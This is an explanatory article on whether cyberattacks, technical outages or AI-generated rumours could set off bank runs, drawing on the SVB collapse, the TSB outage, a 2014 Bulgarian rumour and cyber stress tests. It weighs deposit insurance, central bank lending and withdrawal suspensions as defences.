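A staff study by the FDIC (2026), the agency that insures US bank deposits, followed individual transactions at SVB and two other banks that failed that spring, Signature Bank and First Republic. SVB and Signature lost half their deposits in three business days, and First Republic lost just under half, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. Customers whose deposits were fully insured generally stayed. The largest depositors were the most likely to leave. At SVB, these were customers with about $49 million or more,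 as Banking Dive reported. Fewer than 900 such customers could account for the whole $42 billion.

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) uses SVB as the benchmark for a run that AI makes faster, and suggests that $42 billion could leave a large bank in less than a day. That is plausible, since a few hundred finance directors came close to that at SVB with phones and wire transfers. But the scenario is about how fast a run would go once it had started, and gives no reason to think that a hack would start one.

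A theft would have to be enormous to raise as much doubt about a bank as the losses on SVB's bonds did. The IMF (2024) counted almost $12 billion of direct losses that financial firms worldwide had reported from cyber incidents since 2004, which is less than the paper loss on SVB's bonds. It also estimated that about once a decade, a country's worst cyber incident at a financial firm would cost around $2.2 billion. JPMorgan Chase earns that much in about two weeks, but the same loss would destroy most small banks.

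History also suggests a sound bank has a good chance of surviving a run. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. Bad news about the economy or other banks sometimes set off runs on strong banks, but runs typically led to failure only at weak ones. Strong banks survived by showing that they had money, borrowing from other banks or temporarily refusing to pay out. In a separate review, Correia and Luck (2026) add that creditors of failed banks usually recovered little, which suggests that most banks that failed after runs were already insolvent.

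This is encouraging for a bank that has suffered an outage but made no bad loans. However, the banks in the historical data had days or weeks to find help, while SVB had about 36 hours. Those earlier banks could also open their ledgers to prove they were sound, which a bank might not be able to do after an attack on its records.

### What depositors have done after cyberattacks

The IMF's 2024 study also measured withdrawals after attacks on US banks between 2014 and 2022. The effect was modest overall but larger at smaller banks, where deposits were about 5% below their expected level roughly 18 months after an incident. For a bank with $1 billion of deposits, that is a shortfall of about $50 million, compared with a loss of $250 million in one day at SVB's pace.

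A bank can usually replace 5% of its deposits over 18 months. But the IMF's average comes from incidents that did little to stop customers from making payments, so it is a poor guide to an attack that shuts a bank for a week.

Other studies also find a limited reaction. Emily Wang and Isarin Durongkadej found that insured deposits at US banks often dipped in the quarter when a bank disclosed a breach, according to Elon University's *Elon research examines the financial fallout of bank data breaches*. Insurance would have covered those customers if the bank had failed, so they probably left for another reason, such as anger about their stolen data. In a conference paper, Huynh, Yang and Phan found that withdrawals after cyberattacks were larger in US counties with more media and digital connections, and at branches near the bank's headquarters.

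Digital banking may speed up withdrawals less than the run on SVB suggests. Jacoubian (2025) studied the most extreme outflows at large banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises and found that online banking made them only slightly worse. Most customers are not frightened, even though an app would let them move their money in a minute if they were.

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. TSB did not get fully back to normal until December. About 80,000 of its roughly five million customers, fewer than 2%, switched to another bank that year. Even customers who were justifiably furious had little reason to think that TSB had lost their money.

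### Could the largest banks keep paying?

*Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) examines what would happen if a cyberattack frightened wholesale depositors, which are companies, funds and other institutions with large balances. They may leave even a solvent bank, because a company that cannot reach its account for two days may be unable to pay its staff. In late 2018, the 12 large US financial firms in the study had $2.8 trillion of these deposits and enough cash and easily sold assets to cover about 78% of them.

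In one scenario, half of the wholesale deposits leave within 30 days, and a typical large bank copes. In a harsher one, three quarters leave, and the bank runs moderately short of cash. Its assets are worth enough to cover the withdrawals, but it cannot sell its mortgage bonds fast enough. Duffie and Younger expect it could borrow against them from private lenders or the Federal Reserve. Custody banks, which look after securities for investors, are more exposed because their easily sold assets covered only about half of their wholesale deposits.

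These assumptions look gentle compared with the run on SVB, which lost half of all its deposits in three business days. In the milder scenario, half of the wholesale deposits leave over a month. The largest banks have a much wider mix of customers, so they would probably not lose deposits as fast as SVB did. Still, the study is better evidence that they could survive heavy withdrawals over a month than that they could survive a run in a single day.

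A bank can also have plenty of money but be unable to send it. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk in the U.S. Financial System*, simulated this with data from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. They assumed that an attacked bank could receive payments for a whole day but not make any. When the attacked bank was one of the five busiest, money piled up there, and 6% of the banks in the network ended the day with far smaller reserves than usual. Many of those were very large, so the affected banks held about 38% of all bank assets, not counting the attacked bank's.

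The 38% measures a shortage of cash at the end of one day, which the Federal Reserve could relieve by lending, not the share of the banking system that would fail. An update, *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025), estimated that the shortfall at other banks would rise from $160 billion after one day of an attack to about $1.5 trillion after five. It also found that an attack in late February or early March 2020, when the pandemic had thrown markets into turmoil, would have had about 50% more impact than one in the rest of that year.

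Neither simulation includes frightened depositors, so the real effect could be worse. But the 2020 paper suggests that an attack might weaken a run, because depositors gain little by asking for their money first if the bank's systems are down and it can pay nobody. This helps only the bank under attack, since customers of other banks can still withdraw and may wonder whether their bank is next.

### The outages of November 2026

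A technical fault at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed payments on Monday 16 November 2026, and thousands of people reported trouble with their accounts at several major banks (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). U.S. Bank said its own systems were working but customers might have to wait for payments through Zelle, a service for sending money to friends and family. Zelle's operator said its network was also working and that the delays came from the banks.

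Customers could not easily tell which company was at fault. Users listed Bank of America among the services that were down, although Bussewitz and Sweet found that it was having no problems of its own. Such confusion could spread a panic from one bank to others, because someone whose payment to a Chase customer fails may blame her own bank.

The outage also came during an alarming week. Microsoft's email and office services had failed for hours a few days earlier, and a fault in the air traffic control system had grounded all US flights. Apple and the NSA had outages as well. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence that a cyberattack had caused these failures or that they were connected. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair software flaws, many of which AI had found, so AI may have contributed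 indirectly. The Bank of England had warned that repairs were themselves a risk.

News reports that day described late payments and error messages, but no rush to withdraw money. Chase said early on that it had not suffered a cyberattack and that "customers still have access to their accounts and funds". Depositors had little reason to doubt that the bank was solvent, and anyone who logged in could see their balance was still there.

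This shows that a visible fault at a very large bank need not start a run, even in a week when people were already nervous. But it was a mild test. A smaller bank would have a much harder time reassuring its customers if it had an unexplained outage and showed them wrong balances.

### Rumours

A false story could frighten depositors without any theft or outage. In February 2025, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study in which they showed bank customers AI-generated messages claiming that their money was not safe. About a third said they would be extremely likely to move their money, and a further 27% said somewhat likely. The firms estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift up to £1 million of deposits.

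That estimate depends on people doing what they say they will, and bank customers often don't. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026) reported in March that most US customers would switch banks after a major data breach. Yet the IMF found that deposits fell by about 5% at smaller banks after an attack, and fewer than 2% of TSB's customers switched after months of trouble. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but the gap is very wide. Leaving a bank takes more effort than ticking a box in a survey, because the customer has to open an account elsewhere and move her salary and bills.

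A rumour that a bank is about to fail may be more effective at starting a panic than news of a breach, because it gives people a reason to withdraw their money today. On 27 June 2014, customers of First Investment Bank in Bulgaria withdrew about 10% of its retail deposits after emails and social media posts falsely said that it was short of cash. The authorities had taken over another large Bulgarian bank a week earlier, so the rumour was easy to believe. The state provided emergency cash, and First Investment Bank survived.

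The Bulgarian rumour spread without AI. AI makes such messages cheaper to produce and can add a convincing video of the bank's chief executive. But people still have to believe the story, and that depends a good deal on what else is happening to banks at the time. A campaign that would fail in a calm month could work during a real outage, when many customers would be looking for an explanation.

### What can stop a run

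Deposit insurance is the main reason ordinary savers rarely join bank runs. According to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, deposit insurance and emergency lending by central banks have made runs much less common than they were before the 1930s. The FDIC's findings on 2023 support this, since fully insured customers mostly left their money in the bank.

Deposit insurance does not cover theft, but if refunding a huge theft bankrupted a bank, the insurer would repay customers up to the $250,000 limit. Insurance does not help customers during an outage. A family that cannot buy food with its card has good reason to want money at a second bank, even if its deposits at the first are fully insured.

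Large companies keep far more than $250,000 in their accounts. In March 2023 the US government protected all deposits at SVB and Signature, including the uninsured ones, under a legal exception that GAO, Congress's auditor, later reviewed. Customers cannot count on the government doing this again. Even after that guarantee, money kept leaving, according to Investment Executive's account of the FDIC study. Some companies may have preferred a bank whose future they didn't have to worry about.

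Central bank lending works well when a technical fault leaves a sound bank short of cash. Duffie and Younger recall that in 1985 a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver securities it had agreed to sell. The Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion, and the fault did not become a crisis. But a bank must pledge assets to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and pledging them takes time. SVB ran out of time on its last night while it was still trying to move assets into position to borrow. To survive a run that lasts hours, a bank has to arrange its borrowing beforehand.

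Trading halts are less useful for banks than for stock exchanges. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. The halt gives investors time to check whether alarming news is true. It also briefly keeps a bank's falling share price from frightening its depositors, but they can still withdraw their money. Crypto trades around the clock and has no such halt.

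The closest equivalent for deposits is to suspend withdrawals. In the example of a bank with 100 depositors, those who stay are still slightly better off if 25 people leave, so a firm promise to stop paying after the 25th would remove the reason to rush. But a suspension hurts anyone who needs her money that week. In the summer of 2015, Greece closed its banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Many Greeks had been taking out money for months beforehand, partly because they expected such limits. A suspension works best when depositors don't expect it, so it is hard to plan openly.

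Official statements are the cheapest and quickest measure, but they work only if people believe them, and somebody can fake them. In January 2024, a hacker took over the SEC's social media account and announced that the agency had approved bitcoin funds for ordinary investors. The IMF notes that the false announcement made markets more volatile, and the SEC had to deny it. A fake message on a bank regulator's account telling depositors to withdraw their money could do much more damage in the half hour before anybody corrected it. Regulators can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on several channels where people can check a message.

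### Rehearsing for an attack

Ordinary stress tests check whether a bank has enough capital to survive a recession, but regulators have also begun to run cyber stress tests, which check whether it can restore its services. In the scenario for the Bank of England's 2022 test, bad data had got into the system for everyday payments. The exercise showed that banks might have to choose between restarting quickly, which could pass the bad data on to other banks, and waiting, which would leave people unpaid. The Bank of England normally wants payments finished by the end of the day, but it accepted that a delay might sometimes be safer.

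In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would respond to a cyberattack that got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their main systems. It also required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery exercise, since a written plan can leave out something important. It found that the banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them.

Such tests are less common elsewhere. In a 2023 IMF survey of 74 emerging and developing economies, only 27% included cyber risk in their stress tests, and 8% had a map of the main technical and service connections between their financial firms. Without a map, a regulator may not find out that several banks share a supplier until that supplier fails.

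The tests measure how long a bank takes to restore its data, but not how many customers will keep their money there while they wait. Regulators can't easily test this without frightening real depositors, but they can give people less reason to withdraw their money, for instance by keeping basic payments going. Duffie and Younger suggested an "emergency payment node", a simple bank that would start up in a crisis to carry payments between important financial firms. It resembles the stand-in facility the Bank of England is considering.

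### When nobody can trust the records

Nearly all of these tools depend on accurate records. An insurer has to know how much the bank owed each customer. A central bank has to judge whether the bank is solvent before it lends, and an official who tells people their money is safe has to be able to check whether it is.

Suppose an attacker changes 1,000 balances at a bank with a million customers. The bank discovers the attack but cannot tell which balances are wrong. Each customer has a 99.9% chance of being unaffected, and the total loss may be trivial. But the bank cannot assure any customer that her balance is right or safely pay out the balances it shows. If it freezes accounts while it checks, customers of other banks that use the same software have a reason to withdraw their money before their accounts are frozen too.

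Separate backup records are the best remedy for altered balances, provided they are older than the damage. Eisenbach and colleagues cite evidence that financial firms took more than half a year on average to notice a data breach. If an attacker altered balances unnoticed for that long, about 180 nightly backups would contain false balances, and the bank would have to restore an older one and reconstruct every payment since. However, customers check their balances, and other banks have records of the payments they sent and received, so someone would probably notice large changes much sooner than a theft of data.

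The 2025 simulation by Eisenbach and colleagues has a similar limit. They found that the potential impact of an attack fell in March 2020 once the Federal Reserve had supplied banks with a great deal of cash. But they warn that the simulation may understate the harm if an attack damages a bank's trading books and records, because nobody would then be sure which trades had gone through. A bank that doesn't know whom it owes may have to stay shut until it has worked that out, even if the central bank is willing to lend it everything it needs.
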